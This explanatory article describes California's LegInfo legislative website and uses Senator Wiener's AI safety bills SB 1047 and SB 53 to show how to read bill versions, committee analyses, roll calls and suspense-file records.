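# California Legislative Information: the official record of the state's AI safety bills

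## What the site publishes and why it exists

California Legislative Information, or LegInfo, is the state's official public website for California bills and laws. It publishes every bill introduced in the Legislature since 1999, along with staff reports on each bill, members' votes, and governors' veto messages. It also publishes the current text of the state constitution and of the 29 codes that organize California's statutes by subject.

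The Legislative Counsel runs the site. The title refers to an attorney whom the two houses elect jointly and, in everyday use, to the whole office, the Legislative Counsel Bureau. According to its page about itself, *The Legislative Counsel*, the office dates from 1913. Its lawyers draft bills, give legal opinions and represent the Legislature in court, and its Legislative Data Center operates the computer systems that process the bills. The office says the published information is accurate because the public site draws on those same systems.

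Two of the bills on the site concern the safety of the largest AI models, and State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The Legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a working group to design a policy for such models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025.

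### A bill's path, and where the site records it

Every bill has its own page, with tabs for Text, Votes, History, Bill Analysis, Compare Versions, Status and Today's Law As Amended. *Researching & Tracking Legislation* (Odin, 2025), a set of training slides from a law librarian at the University of San Diego, explains each tab. The California Legislative Counsel's *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet* describes the route a bill takes, which makes the tabs easier to understand.

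The Legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80, and works in two-year sessions. A member with an idea for a law sends it to the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft the bill. The member, now the bill's author, introduces it in his or her own house, where it gets a number starting with SB for a Senate bill or AB for an Assembly bill. The Text tab then shows the "introduced" version, below a digest in which the Legislative Counsel summarizes existing law and what the bill would change. Neither house may act on a bill other than the budget for 30 days after its introduction unless three-fourths of the members waive the wait.

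A bill's first version may have little in common with its last. Some legislators introduce a "spot bill", which makes a trivial change to a code section as a placeholder for later text. Members can also "gut and amend" a bill, replacing its entire contents. A citation therefore needs the date of the version as well as the bill number.

After introduction, the bill goes to the rules committee, which assigns it to a policy committee by subject. Before the hearing, staff write a committee analysis, a report on one version of the bill for the members about to vote on it. The analysis explains how the bill is intended to change current law, gives background, and typically lists the organizations for and against. The site posts it under Bill Analysis. At the hearing, the author presents the bill, witnesses may testify, and the committee votes. The Votes tab has the roll call, which shows how each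 member voted and which members have no vote recorded.

If the committee amends the bill, the site adds a new version to the list in the Text tab, and Compare Versions marks the differences between any two. Newcomers can misread the italics and struck-out words in an amended version. According to the California Globe, a news site, these show only what has changed since the previous version of the bill, not what the bill would change in the law. To see the changes to the law, a reader has to open Today's Law As Amended.

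A bill that would cost the state money must also pass the appropriations committee of each house. The Legislative Counsel decides which bills count as fiscal and marks them at the end of the digest. The appropriations committee can place a costly bill on its suspense file, a list of bills that it holds back and decides on together at a later hearing. Many bills stop there, and the History tab, a dated list of every action on a bill, usually records this as "held under submission", meaning that no member moved to send the bill on.

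Bills that pass committee go to the floor, where the whole house meets. Staff prepare another report, the floor analysis, and the members vote by roll call. An ordinary bill needs a majority of the full membership, which is 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly, so an absence counts the same as a no vote. Bills that appropriate money or take effect immediately ordinarily need two-thirds, which is 27 votes in the Senate or 54 in the Assembly.

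The second house then repeats the procedure. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote on whether to accept the amendments, a step called concurrence. The Senate accepted the amendments to SB 53 on September 13, 2025, by a vote of 29 to 8 with three senators absent, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a private tracking service's copy of the record. If the Senate had refused, three members from each house would have met in a conference committee to look for a compromise.

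After both houses pass a bill in identical form, it is enrolled, meaning that clerks proofread it once more and deliver it to the governor. The governor can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. When a bill becomes law, the Secretary of State files it and gives it a chapter number, which makes it "chaptered". SB 53 is Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025. SB 1047 has an enrolled version but no chaptered one. The Status tab summarizes a bill's current position, so it is the quickest place to check whether an enrolled bill became law.

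### What the Legislative Counsel must publish

Nearly all of this is on the web because a statute requires it. Section 10248 of the Government Code lists twelve items that the Legislative Counsel must make public in electronic form, and LegInfo is where the office does so, as Micheli (2024), in *What Information Has to Be on the LegInfo Website?*, points out. Six of the twelve make up the record of a bill:

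- its text in every form (introduced, amended, enrolled and chaptered)
- its history
- its status
- all analyses by legislative committees
- all vote information
- any veto message

The site also publishes the legislative calendar with its hearing schedules and committee lists, video recordings of proceedings, the state's codes and constitution, all statutes enacted since January 1, 1993, and a link to a list of reports that state and local agencies must submit to the Legislature.

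According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Public computer network; required legislative information*, information must go online "in the shortest feasible time" after it reaches the Counsel's own system, but the section sets no deadline in hours or days. The Counsel may not charge for access, and may keep personal information about a reader only to serve that reader. Anyone may take all or part of the data. The office must also publish any public documentation on its file formats, which matters a good deal to people who want to process thousands of bills by computer. Bulk access to the data became the subject of a lawsuit in 2008.

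The duty to publish bills, analyses and votes covers "each current legislative session", but the office also keeps old sessions online in two databases. The Sacramento County Public Law Library's *California Legislative History* describes the older one as covering 1993 to 2016 and the present one as starting in 1999. The newer site is easier to use, but the older one occasionally holds more for the years both cover.

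For a long time it was less clear who owned the material. Under section 10248, the state does not give up any copyright by publishing it. The Legislature settled the question in 2016 with AB 884, which added section 10248.5. Under that section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 10248.5*, everything the Counsel publishes under section 10248 is in the public domain, and the state keeps no copyright or other proprietary interest in it. A newspaper or company can therefore republish an analysis of SB 53 in full without permission.

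### AB 1624 and the end of paid access

Before 1994, the public could read bills, but following them closely took money or a trip to Sacramento. Paper copies were available at the Capitol bill room, and the Legislature sent them to 98 libraries and 61 colleges that requested them. Another 1,718 subscribers paid for delivery, from $140 for the index alone to $2,545 for the full service. These figures come from the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis Third Reading AB 1624* (1993), a floor analysis written for the Senate.

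The electronic version cost more. The Legislative Counsel sold its database to two Sacramento firms, State Net and Legi-Tech, which organized the data and resold it for $4,000 to $6,000 a year, according to the analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Users Seek Direct Link to Legislative Files* put the typical price at $1,000 to $3,000. The Counsel earned $366,000 a year from these sales, but state agencies spent $285,000 a year buying the same data back from the firms to track bills that affected their budgets, so the state as a whole netted about $81,000 a year. Cities, counties and public-interest groups also paid for the data.

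Debra Bowen, a Democratic Assembly member from Marina del Rey, introduced AB 1624 in March 1993 to change this. Her first version would have sent the data daily to the State Library, which would have passed it on to the public by modem. The California Assembly Committee on Rules' *Bill Analysis AB 1624* (1993) called the cost of wide distribution "unknown but potentially enormous" and warned that, without studies of what the public needed, the effort might be "predestined to fail". Later amendments replaced the library with "the largest nonproprietary, nonprofit cooperative public computer network", which meant the internet. The phrase is still in section 10248.

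The committee's chairman, John Burton, objected for a different reason. He argued that the two firms were paying for the data, and that anyone who got it for free and profited from it should repay the taxpayers. Bowen answered that the taxpayers had already paid, through legislators' salaries and the $25 million it cost to run the data center. Her argument looks stronger on the state's own numbers, because agencies' purchases offset so much of the revenue. Burton's position still worried her, because the bill would probably have to return to his committee, and she and her staff conceded that his opposition could kill it.

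The Assembly passed AB 1624 by 78 to 0 in June, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Assembly Approves March Primary*, the bill went to the governor without a "no" vote in either house. The California Legislature's *Current Bill Status* (1993) lists it as Chapter 1235, filed on October 11, 1993.

The Counsel's older server holds that status page, the two analyses and one committee roll call, so the archive's first bills include the one that created it. The roll call, the California Legislature's *Votes* (1993), shows the Senate Rules Committee approving the bill 5 to 0 on August 18. Nicholas Petris, who voted aye, told a hearing that month that he liked the idea but that the average citizen "doesn't know beans" about the Capitol and doesn't care. The floor analysis lists dozens of supporters, including Apple Computer, the Sierra Club and the League of Women Voters, and about 640 letters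 from individuals. It lists no opponents, so AB 1624 looks uncontested in the surviving file, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported in September that Legi-Tech opposed the bill as it then stood.

The service opened on Friday, January 21, 1994. Jim Warren, a technology columnist who had helped draft the bill, announced it the next day in *Calif legislation, statutes & constitution NOW ONLINE* (1994). There was no website yet, so readers fetched files by FTP, an early method of copying files between computers, or emailed a command and received the file in reply. The California Legislative Counsel Bureau's *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information over Internet* (1994) began by explaining what the internet was, and suggested that people without a connection try their public library. For each bill, the server already held the text of every version, the analyses, the status, the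 history, the votes and any veto message, which is much the same division as the tabs on today's site.

Warren cited the National Conference of State Legislatures for the view that California was the first state to put almost all of this online for free. Hawaii had an earlier but narrower service. According to *Legislatures hit cyberspace*, an article from the period, a system linked to the University of Hawaii and dating from 1991 was already giving internet users bill texts, bill status and hearing notices.

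### Proposition 54: publication before the vote

AB 1624 required the Legislative Counsel to publish quickly, but legislators could still amend a bill and pass it soon afterwards, without waiting for anyone to read the changes. Voters changed that in November 2016 by approving Proposition 54, which amended the state constitution and related statutes.

Online publication began as a service to readers, but Proposition 54 made it a requirement for passing a bill. The Legislature may now pass a bill only after its final text, with all amendments, has been online for at least 72 hours. The only exception, according to the California Legislative Analyst's *Legislature. Legislation and Proceedings. Initiative Constitutional Amendment and Statute*, written for the voter guide, is for emergencies. The governor must first have declared one, and the house about to vote on the bill must then agree, by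 a two-thirds vote, not to wait the full 72 hours.

The rule also lets readers use dates to infer which version of a bill passed. The Assembly's privacy committee heard the September 5 version of SB 53 on September 11, 2025, and the Senate gave its final approval on September 13. Any amendment made on or after September 11 would have been less than 72 hours old at the final vote, so unless there was an emergency, the Senate must have approved the same text that the committee heard.

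Proposition 54 also required the Legislature, starting January 1, 2018, to record all its public meetings, post the recordings within 24 hours and keep them available for download for at least 20 years. Previously, the Legislature streamed most but not all of its meetings, and state law barred the use of Assembly recordings for political or commercial purposes. Now anyone may use the recordings for any legitimate purpose without a fee. The Legislative Analyst expected the change to cost $1 million to $2 million at the start and about $1 million a year after that, less than 1 percent of the Legislature's budget. The recordings are now one of the twelve items in section 10248.

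### Whether the online text is legally official

LegInfo is an official website, but publication there does not by itself make a text an official legal text. A separate law, the California Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2012), governs whether a text is official (Government Code section 10290 onward). It covers only the constitution, the statutes and the codes, and applies to material first published electronically on or after July 1, 2015.

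The Legislative Counsel Bureau is the official publisher of those three. If it publishes a text only electronically, it must designate the electronic record as official. If it also publishes the text in another form, such as print, that designation is optional. Once it designates an electronic record as official, the Bureau must authenticate the text (give users a way to check that their copy is unaltered), preserve it, and keep it permanently available. The law presumes that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes its authenticity must prove the point by a preponderance of the evidence (show that it is more likely than not).

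The Bureau chose digitally signed PDF files, in which standard software can detect tampering. *The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act Implementation in California and Minnesota* (Timmons, Servin and Orr, 2014) showed samples for chaptered bills, whole codes, single code sections and the constitution, and gave spring 2015 as the expected date for the files to appear on LegInfo. By September 2016 the Bureau was working on long-term storage. *The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act Implementation in California* (Servin, 2016) described a plan to archive chaptered bills and codes every six months, as PDF and as plain structured text.

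These slides cover the technology, not any formal designation, and law librarians have been slow to call the online codes official. In a research guide, the University of San Diego tells students that California has no "official" code and refers them to the two commercial editions, West's and Deering's. Print is hardly a practical alternative for the annual volumes of statutes, because as of 2023 the Sacramento library's most recent volume was for 2008.

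The chaptered text of SB 53 is a statute, so the act covers it, and a signed and designated copy is presumed accurate. SB 1047 never became a statute, so the act does not cover any of its versions. It also does not cover the earlier versions of SB 53 or any analysis, roll call or veto message on the site. Readers who use these documents rely on the Legislative Counsel's ordinary care in publishing them, with no statutory guarantee.

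## Bill texts and amendments: how SB 1047 and SB 53 changed

SB 1047 went through twelve versions in seven months. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the introduced version of February 7, 2024, ten amended versions dated March 20 to August 22, and the enrolled version of September 3. Amendments between May and September changed which AI models the bill covered, which state body would oversee them, and whether executives risked prosecution for perjury. SB 53 changed about as much the following year.

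### How to read a version

An amended version of a bill opens with the dates of all its amendments so far, newest first, so readers can tell which version a copy is from its top line. For example, the June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the tracking service LegiPlex reproduces, lists one Assembly date above five Senate dates.

A second clue in the official PDFs is the number at the foot of each page, which appears to start at 99 and drop by one with each version. In the California Legislature's PDFs, it is 99 in the introduced text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024); 96 in the fourth version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024); and 88 in the twelfth, the enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The enrolled PDF also has a blank after "CHAPTER"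 for a number that SB 1047 never received.

A list of the code sections that the bill would add or change comes next, followed by the digest. The digest is the quickest way to get an overview of a long bill, but it omits most of the numbers. All twelve digests of SB 1047 refer to a "covered model, as defined", so none gives the $100 million threshold added in June. SB 53's digest mentions a civil penalty but not its amount. The phrases "as defined", "as specified" and "as prescribed" usually mean that the details are in the bill text below the digest.

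The digest can also be wrong. In CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the record on its Digital Democracy site, the chaptered digest describes a public disclosure exemption for certain assessments of catastrophic risk from "internet use". Elsewhere it describes these as assessments of risk from developers' *internal* use of their own models, which is clearly what the drafters meant. The error first appears in the September 5 version, and nobody corrected it before the bill became law.

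Four labels after the digest show the vote required, whether the bill appropriates money, whether it must go to a fiscal committee, and whether it creates a "state-mandated local program", meaning work the state imposes on local governments. Creating or expanding a crime counts as such a program. The last label on SB 1047 was "yes" because the bill expanded the crime of perjury.

The markup in a bill's text shows only the latest round of changes. The $100 million threshold is marked as an insertion in the June 5 version but appears as ordinary text in the June 20 version, so someone who opened only the later one could mistake it for part of the original bill. Comparing that version with the introduced one in Compare Versions would show that the threshold was added later. Today's Law As Amended helps little with the history of SB 1047 or SB 53, because both bills only added new sections to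 the codes, so there was no existing wording to mark up.

Copies on other websites often lose the formatting, which leaves struck and inserted words next to each other. In CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the August 19 version provides for a board of "five nine members" and refers to a risk that a model "can will cause" harm. In each pair, the first word is the old text and the second replaces it.

### Three provisions of SB 1047

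As enrolled, SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to write a safety and security protocol before training began, and to be able to shut the model down. It would have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could have sued developers for violations.

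The table gives the main changes to three provisions.

| Version | Covered model | Frontier Model Division | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance | New office in the Department of Technology | Perjury applies to a safety determination, not to the annual certification |
| April 16 | | | Perjury applies to the annual certification too |
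| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million in computing costs | | |
| June 20 | | Moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a new board | |
| August 19 | New $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models | Removed, but the board remains | "Statement of compliance", with no mention of perjury |

**Covered model.** The introduced version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations "in 2024", along with any model likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The phrase "in 2024" could have limited the main test to models trained that year, but Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted in a footnote to their analysis that it was there by mistake.

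By May 16 the phrase was no longer in the main test but remained in the performance test, which covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so over time this test would have covered models trained with less and less of it.

The June 5 version removed the performance test and added a cost test. The bill now covered a model only if it passed the 10^26 threshold "and the cost of that quantity of computing power would exceed" $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Falling prices could therefore eventually have excluded even a very large model.

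The bill later covered fine-tuned models too, meaning existing models trained further on new data. By July 3, a covered model fine-tuned using at least 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a new covered model. The August 19 version added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

The same $10 million condition was added to the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included copies fine-tuned with less computing power. Under a literal reading of the new wording, a copy fine-tuned for under $10 million was neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative. The enrolled version still had this gap.

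The $100 million figure was in circulation four months before it appeared in the bill. On February 8, the day after the bill was introduced, *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, put the cost of training a model at the 10^26 threshold at more than $100 million. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from a website promoting the bill, used the same figure and also applied it to "other models with similar capabilities".

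Supporters could defend the figure in the summaries as a reasonable estimate of what so much computing cost at the time. But the introduced text set no minimum cost, and it would have covered a far cheaper model that performed similarly. People worried about small developers were therefore right about the bill as then drafted, even though the summaries seemed to reassure them. The June 5 amendment resolved the disagreement by writing the figure into the definition.

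In September 2025, the supporters' page still mentioned models with similar capabilities and disclosure to a state department. But the June amendments had removed the similar-capability test and taken the Frontier Model Division out of the Department of Technology more than a year earlier.

As introduced, SB 1047 would have created the Frontier Model Division to review developers' certifications, publish summaries of them, issue safety standards and advise the Attorney General. The division would have charged developers fees to cover its costs.

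The June 20 version put the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. It also required the Division to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, updating the definition of a covered model, so the bill's thresholds would have been only a starting point.

The August 19 amendment removed the Division, its fees and its fund. It kept the board and expanded it to nine members, so descriptions of the amendment as the end of a proposed new regulator were only partly right. The amendment also transferred the power to write regulations to the Government Operations Agency, subject to the board's approval, and directed developers' reports to the Attorney General.

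**Penalty of perjury.** At first, the perjury penalty applied to developers who sought to avoid most of the bill's duties. A developer could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, but had to certify its basis under penalty of perjury. Other developers of covered models had to submit an annual certification signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, but the text did not mention perjury for that certification.

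On April 16 the digest first described the annual certification as "under penalty of perjury". The same version renamed the safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The June 20 version removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to sign a certification.

The August 19 version replaced "certification under penalty of perjury" with "statement of compliance". It also removed the digest's sentence on expanding the crime of perjury and the section explaining why the state would not reimburse local governments for the cost of a new crime.

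Most of the other August 19 changes also favored developers. In several places, a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety became a duty to take "reasonable care". The largest penalties, which for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, would now apply only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. One change was stricter on developers, moving the start of mandatory independent audits from 2028 to 2026.

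### Four days without a text

The Assembly Appropriations Committee decided on the amendments on Thursday, August 15, but the amended version is dated Monday, August 19. In between, the public had descriptions of the changes but no official text to check them against.

The results sheet from that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024), lists each bill's author, subject and outcome, such as "Do pass as amended" or "Hold in committee", but not the amendments. The website promoting SB 1047 published a longer account, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which summarized the changes by topic and referred readers to the bill's text, "which will be updated in the coming days". People who wanted to judge the amendments during those four days therefore depended heavily on the bill's supporters. A summary was also unlikely to reveal a problem like the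 gap in the definition of a derivative, which depends on where a single phrase falls.

The Legislature also keeps amendments elsewhere. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for August 19, all amendments the Assembly considered that day were on file with its Chief Clerk and "available on request". This helps people who know to ask, but it doesn't replace publishing the text online.

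A committee can avoid the delay by printing the proposed text in its analysis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), prepared for the June 18 hearing, analyzed the bill "as proposed to be amended" and included the proposed text in full, two days before the amended version appeared. The 72-hour rule does not require this because it applies only to the final vote.

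### SB 53: from a narrow bill to a transparency law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025). The version the Senate approved in May was much narrower than the eventual law. It covered two subjects from SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster for research.

Amendments in July added the safety rules. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how they tested their models for catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General. They would also need an independent audit every year from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explained that the late start would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, and that the audits followed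 a recommendation from the working group Newsom had convened after his veto.

In *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, Bennett (2025) analyzed the July 8 version of the bill for a hearing on July 16. The heading on the website that hosts this copy of the analysis wrongly gives July 8 as the hearing date.

The bill next went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Two days before the vote, Wiener said he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The committee passed the bill on Friday, August 29. The next version, again dated four days after the decision, on Tuesday, September 2, omitted the audits. The timing suggests that removing them was a concession to the industry, but a redline cannot show who asked for a change.

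A much broader rewrite followed on September 5. The table compares earlier terms with those of the chaptered law. It draws on the digests, a late analysis the California Legislature published on LegInfo, and, for the final revenue threshold, the policy tracking firm MultiState (2025).

| Provision | Earlier version | Chaptered version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
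| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Where incident reports go | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protections for contractors | Yes | No |

The rewrite renamed the "safety and security protocol" a "frontier AI framework". The earlier text required a developer to describe its testing procedures in specific detail. Under the new version, according to the digest, a developer would describe how it "approaches" matters such as incorporating national and international standards. Developers would also no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. They would instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential.

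One late change broadened the bill, though others narrowed it. Until September 5, the digest described the ban on silencing or punishing whistleblowers as applying to a "large developer". The new version replaced "large" with "frontier", which extended the ban to smaller companies that train frontier models. The revenue threshold therefore does not limit every part of the law.

### What SB 53 requires and where to find it

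The chaptered law applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That number comes from SB 1047, but many of the earlier bill's requirements do not reappear. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it has no counterpart to SB 1047's rules for the operators of large computing clusters. LegiScan lists the three places where the new law sits:

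- **Business and Professions Code, from section 22757.10:** the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office must set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.
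- **Government Code, section 11546.8:** CalCompute. A consortium must design a framework for the computing cluster, and the Government Operations Agency must send its report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, but only if the Legislature provides the money.
- **Labor Code, from section 1107:** whistleblower protections. Frontier developers may not stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, and may not retaliate against those who do. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

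The law also overrides local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025, that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The chaptered version on SB 53's page preserves the law as Newsom signed it. If the Legislature later amends these sections, the changes will appear in the codes and on the amending bill's page, so readers can check a current duty by looking up its section number in the codes.

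## Committee analyses, votes and the veto: how to read them

LegInfo has twelve analyses of SB 1047. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a private site's copy of the record, lists four from policy committees, three from appropriations committees and five from floor staff. Each analysis covers one version of the bill, so the next amendment can make it out of date. For example, the Assembly has floor analyses dated August 21 and August 23, 2024, because members amended the bill on August 22. The version date is at the top of the first page, and readers can check it against the Text tab before relying on the analysis.

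### A policy committee's analysis

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote a 38-page analysis of SB 1047 for a hearing on April 2, 2024. It covers the March 20 version of the bill and opens with a two-sentence digest. Committee staff write this digest, which is separate from the Legislative Counsel's digest in the bill.

The executive summary lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as the bill's sponsors. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and often proposed it, not the bill's author. Tracking sites can confuse the two. LegiScan, for instance, calls the legislators "sponsors".

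The section on existing law has only three entries. Two describe the state's Department of Technology, and the third gives the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. California had very little law on the safety of AI models for the bill to change.

The analysis then lists 19 numbered points on what the bill would do. They are easier to follow than the bill, but they don't always match it. For example, the summary of the test for a covered model leaves out the stray phrase "in 2024", which was still in the March 20 text. Only the footnote mentions the phrase, adding that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

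Staff give their own views in the comments, which take up most of the document. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill put developers in a catch-22, because they had to determine that a model was safe before training it but could not test a model that did not yet exist. Staff replied that developers only had to decide beforehand *whether* they could make that determination. If not, they could still train the model with safeguards in place.

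On other points, staff agreed with the critics. They wrote that the definition of a covered model "suffers from a lack of clarity" because it did not specify who would choose the benchmarks for comparing models. They also suggested that independent audits might be critical, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit supporting the bill, had argued. Mandatory audits were added to the bill in June, so an analysis can be an early sign of amendments.

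Staff may also argue openly for a bill. In June, the Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote in a published analysis that SB 1047's requirements "are not onerous" and called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. Passages like these are the staff's opinion, even though they appear in an official document.

The April analysis ends by listing 41 supporters, including the three sponsors, and nine opponents, followed by related bills. Those totals are a poor measure of support because all nine opponents are associations, several of which represent many companies, while the supporters include student groups at Harvard and MIT. The executive summary also mentions support from "labor organizations", but the list has only one, a district council of ironworkers.

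The lists also record positions at only one point in time. Google, Meta and OpenAI are on neither list, but by late August all three opposed the bill, according to CalMatters.

### Cost estimates and floor analyses

An appropriations analysis mainly estimates what a bill would cost the state. A floor analysis summarizes the earlier analyses, usually including those cost estimates, and adds the recent amendments and the votes so far.

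SB 53 shows how copying can introduce errors into these estimates. Two floor analyses from September 2025 cover the September 5 version of the bill: Bennett's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the Assembly, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). They give different figures, though both cite the Assembly Appropriations Committee as the source.

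| State body | Assembly floor analysis | Senate floor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Possibly low millions of dollars a year | No estimate |
| Department of Technology | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year | No estimate |
| Department of Justice | At least low hundreds of thousands if it hires enforcement staff | About $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year |
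| Government Operations Agency, for CalCompute | $2.5 million in total | $2.5 million in total |

The Senate figures appear to be based on an earlier version of the bill. They include eight Department of Justice positions for work such as reviewing incident reports, but the September 5 amendments sent those reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Assembly figures are consistent with that change, so they are the better guide to the final law.

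Other parts of the Senate analysis are out of date. It quotes a letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, attacking a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the September 5 version of the bill used annual revenue instead. The Chamber of Progress is also missing from the analysis's list of opponents, which staff had checked on September 9. Anthropic, the AI company, is missing from the list of supporters, although the Assembly analysis quotes its letter of support at length.

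The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were more open about the problem in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), prepared for the September 11 hearing. They cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the recent amendments, and they separated groups that opposed the bill outright from those that would oppose it unless the author amended it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were in the second group, but the Senate analysis lists all three simply as opponents.

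### What the votes measure

Both bills passed each house comfortably, and then the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments.

| Vote | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage | 32–1 (May 21) | 37–0 (May 28) |
| Assembly | 48–16 (August 28) | 59–7 (September 12) |
| Senate, concurrence | 30–9 (August 29) | 29–8 (September 13) |

The Senate voted 37–0 for the bill in May, before it contained the safety rules for developers, so that vote doesn't show support for those rules. The Senate's only vote on the final text was the 29–8 concurrence vote in September. Only three senators had no vote recorded in May, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had voted for the earlier version.

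The privacy committee's September analysis nevertheless has "SENATE VOTE: 37-0" in its heading, just below the date of the new version. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that SB 53 had returned to the committee under Assembly Rule 77.2 after substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

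SB 53 did better than SB 1047 in the Assembly, with 11 more ayes and nine fewer noes. But in the Senate concurrence votes, its final text got one fewer aye than SB 1047's, so the votes don't clearly show that SB 53 was much more popular.

### No vote recorded

Readers cannot tell from a roll call why a member's vote is missing. Senate analyses use the phrase "no vote recorded", while the Assembly's abbreviation, "ABS, ABST OR NV", covers members who were absent, abstained or did not vote. LegiScan counts all such members as absent, so the three senators it lists as absent for SB 53's concurrence vote may have been present.

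Because a missing vote has the same effect as a no, some members may withhold a vote to oppose a bill quietly, but others may be in another hearing. Assembly Member Diane Dixon voted for SB 53 in the privacy committee in July and again in September, but had no vote recorded when the Appropriations Committee passed it on August 29. Readers can't tell from her record alone whether she objected to that version or missed the vote for another reason.

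Assembly Member Macedo's record is more informative, but only when read alongside the versions of the bill. She voted for SB 53 in the Judiciary Committee on July 1, before the safety rules were added. She had no vote recorded in the privacy committee on July 16, and voted against the bill there on September 11. This sequence is consistent with an objection to the new rules, but roll calls don't record members' reasons.

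### What suspense-file entries disclose

Both bills went through the suspense file in each house. According to the California Legislature's voting record, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to place SB 1047 there on May 6, 2024, and 5–0 to release it ten days later. In the first vote, members agreed only to postpone their decision, so the 7–0 count doesn't show unanimous support for the bill.

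The Assembly histories are less detailed. They show that the Appropriations Committee placed SB 1047 on the file on August 7, 2024, and SB 53 on August 20, 2025, but they give no vote counts for these actions. The committee later released SB 1047 by a vote of 11 to 3 and SB 53 by 11 to 1.

For a bill that the committee releases, the entries show when the committee acted, the result and how members voted on the release, but not what the committee changed, who asked for the changes or why the members agreed. SB 53's entry for August 29 is just "Do pass as amended", which doesn't show that the amended version would drop the audits.

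A bill that stays on the file leaves even less of a record, because it never gets a final vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 lists two earlier AI bills that ended this way. SB 313 would have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, and AB 1576 would have set up an AI working group. Readers learn where each bill stopped but not whether cost was the real reason.

### Three vote counts that disagree

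The Senate floor analysis of SB 53 gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, with the note "Roll call vote not available". LegiScan's copy of the record lists 59–7. Staff finished the analysis at 10:23 p.m. on September 12, the day of the vote, so they were probably working from an early count.

An Assembly vote count can change after the result is announced. Under Assembly Rule 104, which the California Globe quotes, members who missed a vote can add theirs before adjournment that legislative day if nobody objects and the outcome stays the same. This would account for the 14 extra ayes. The bill needed only 41 votes, so it had passed without them.

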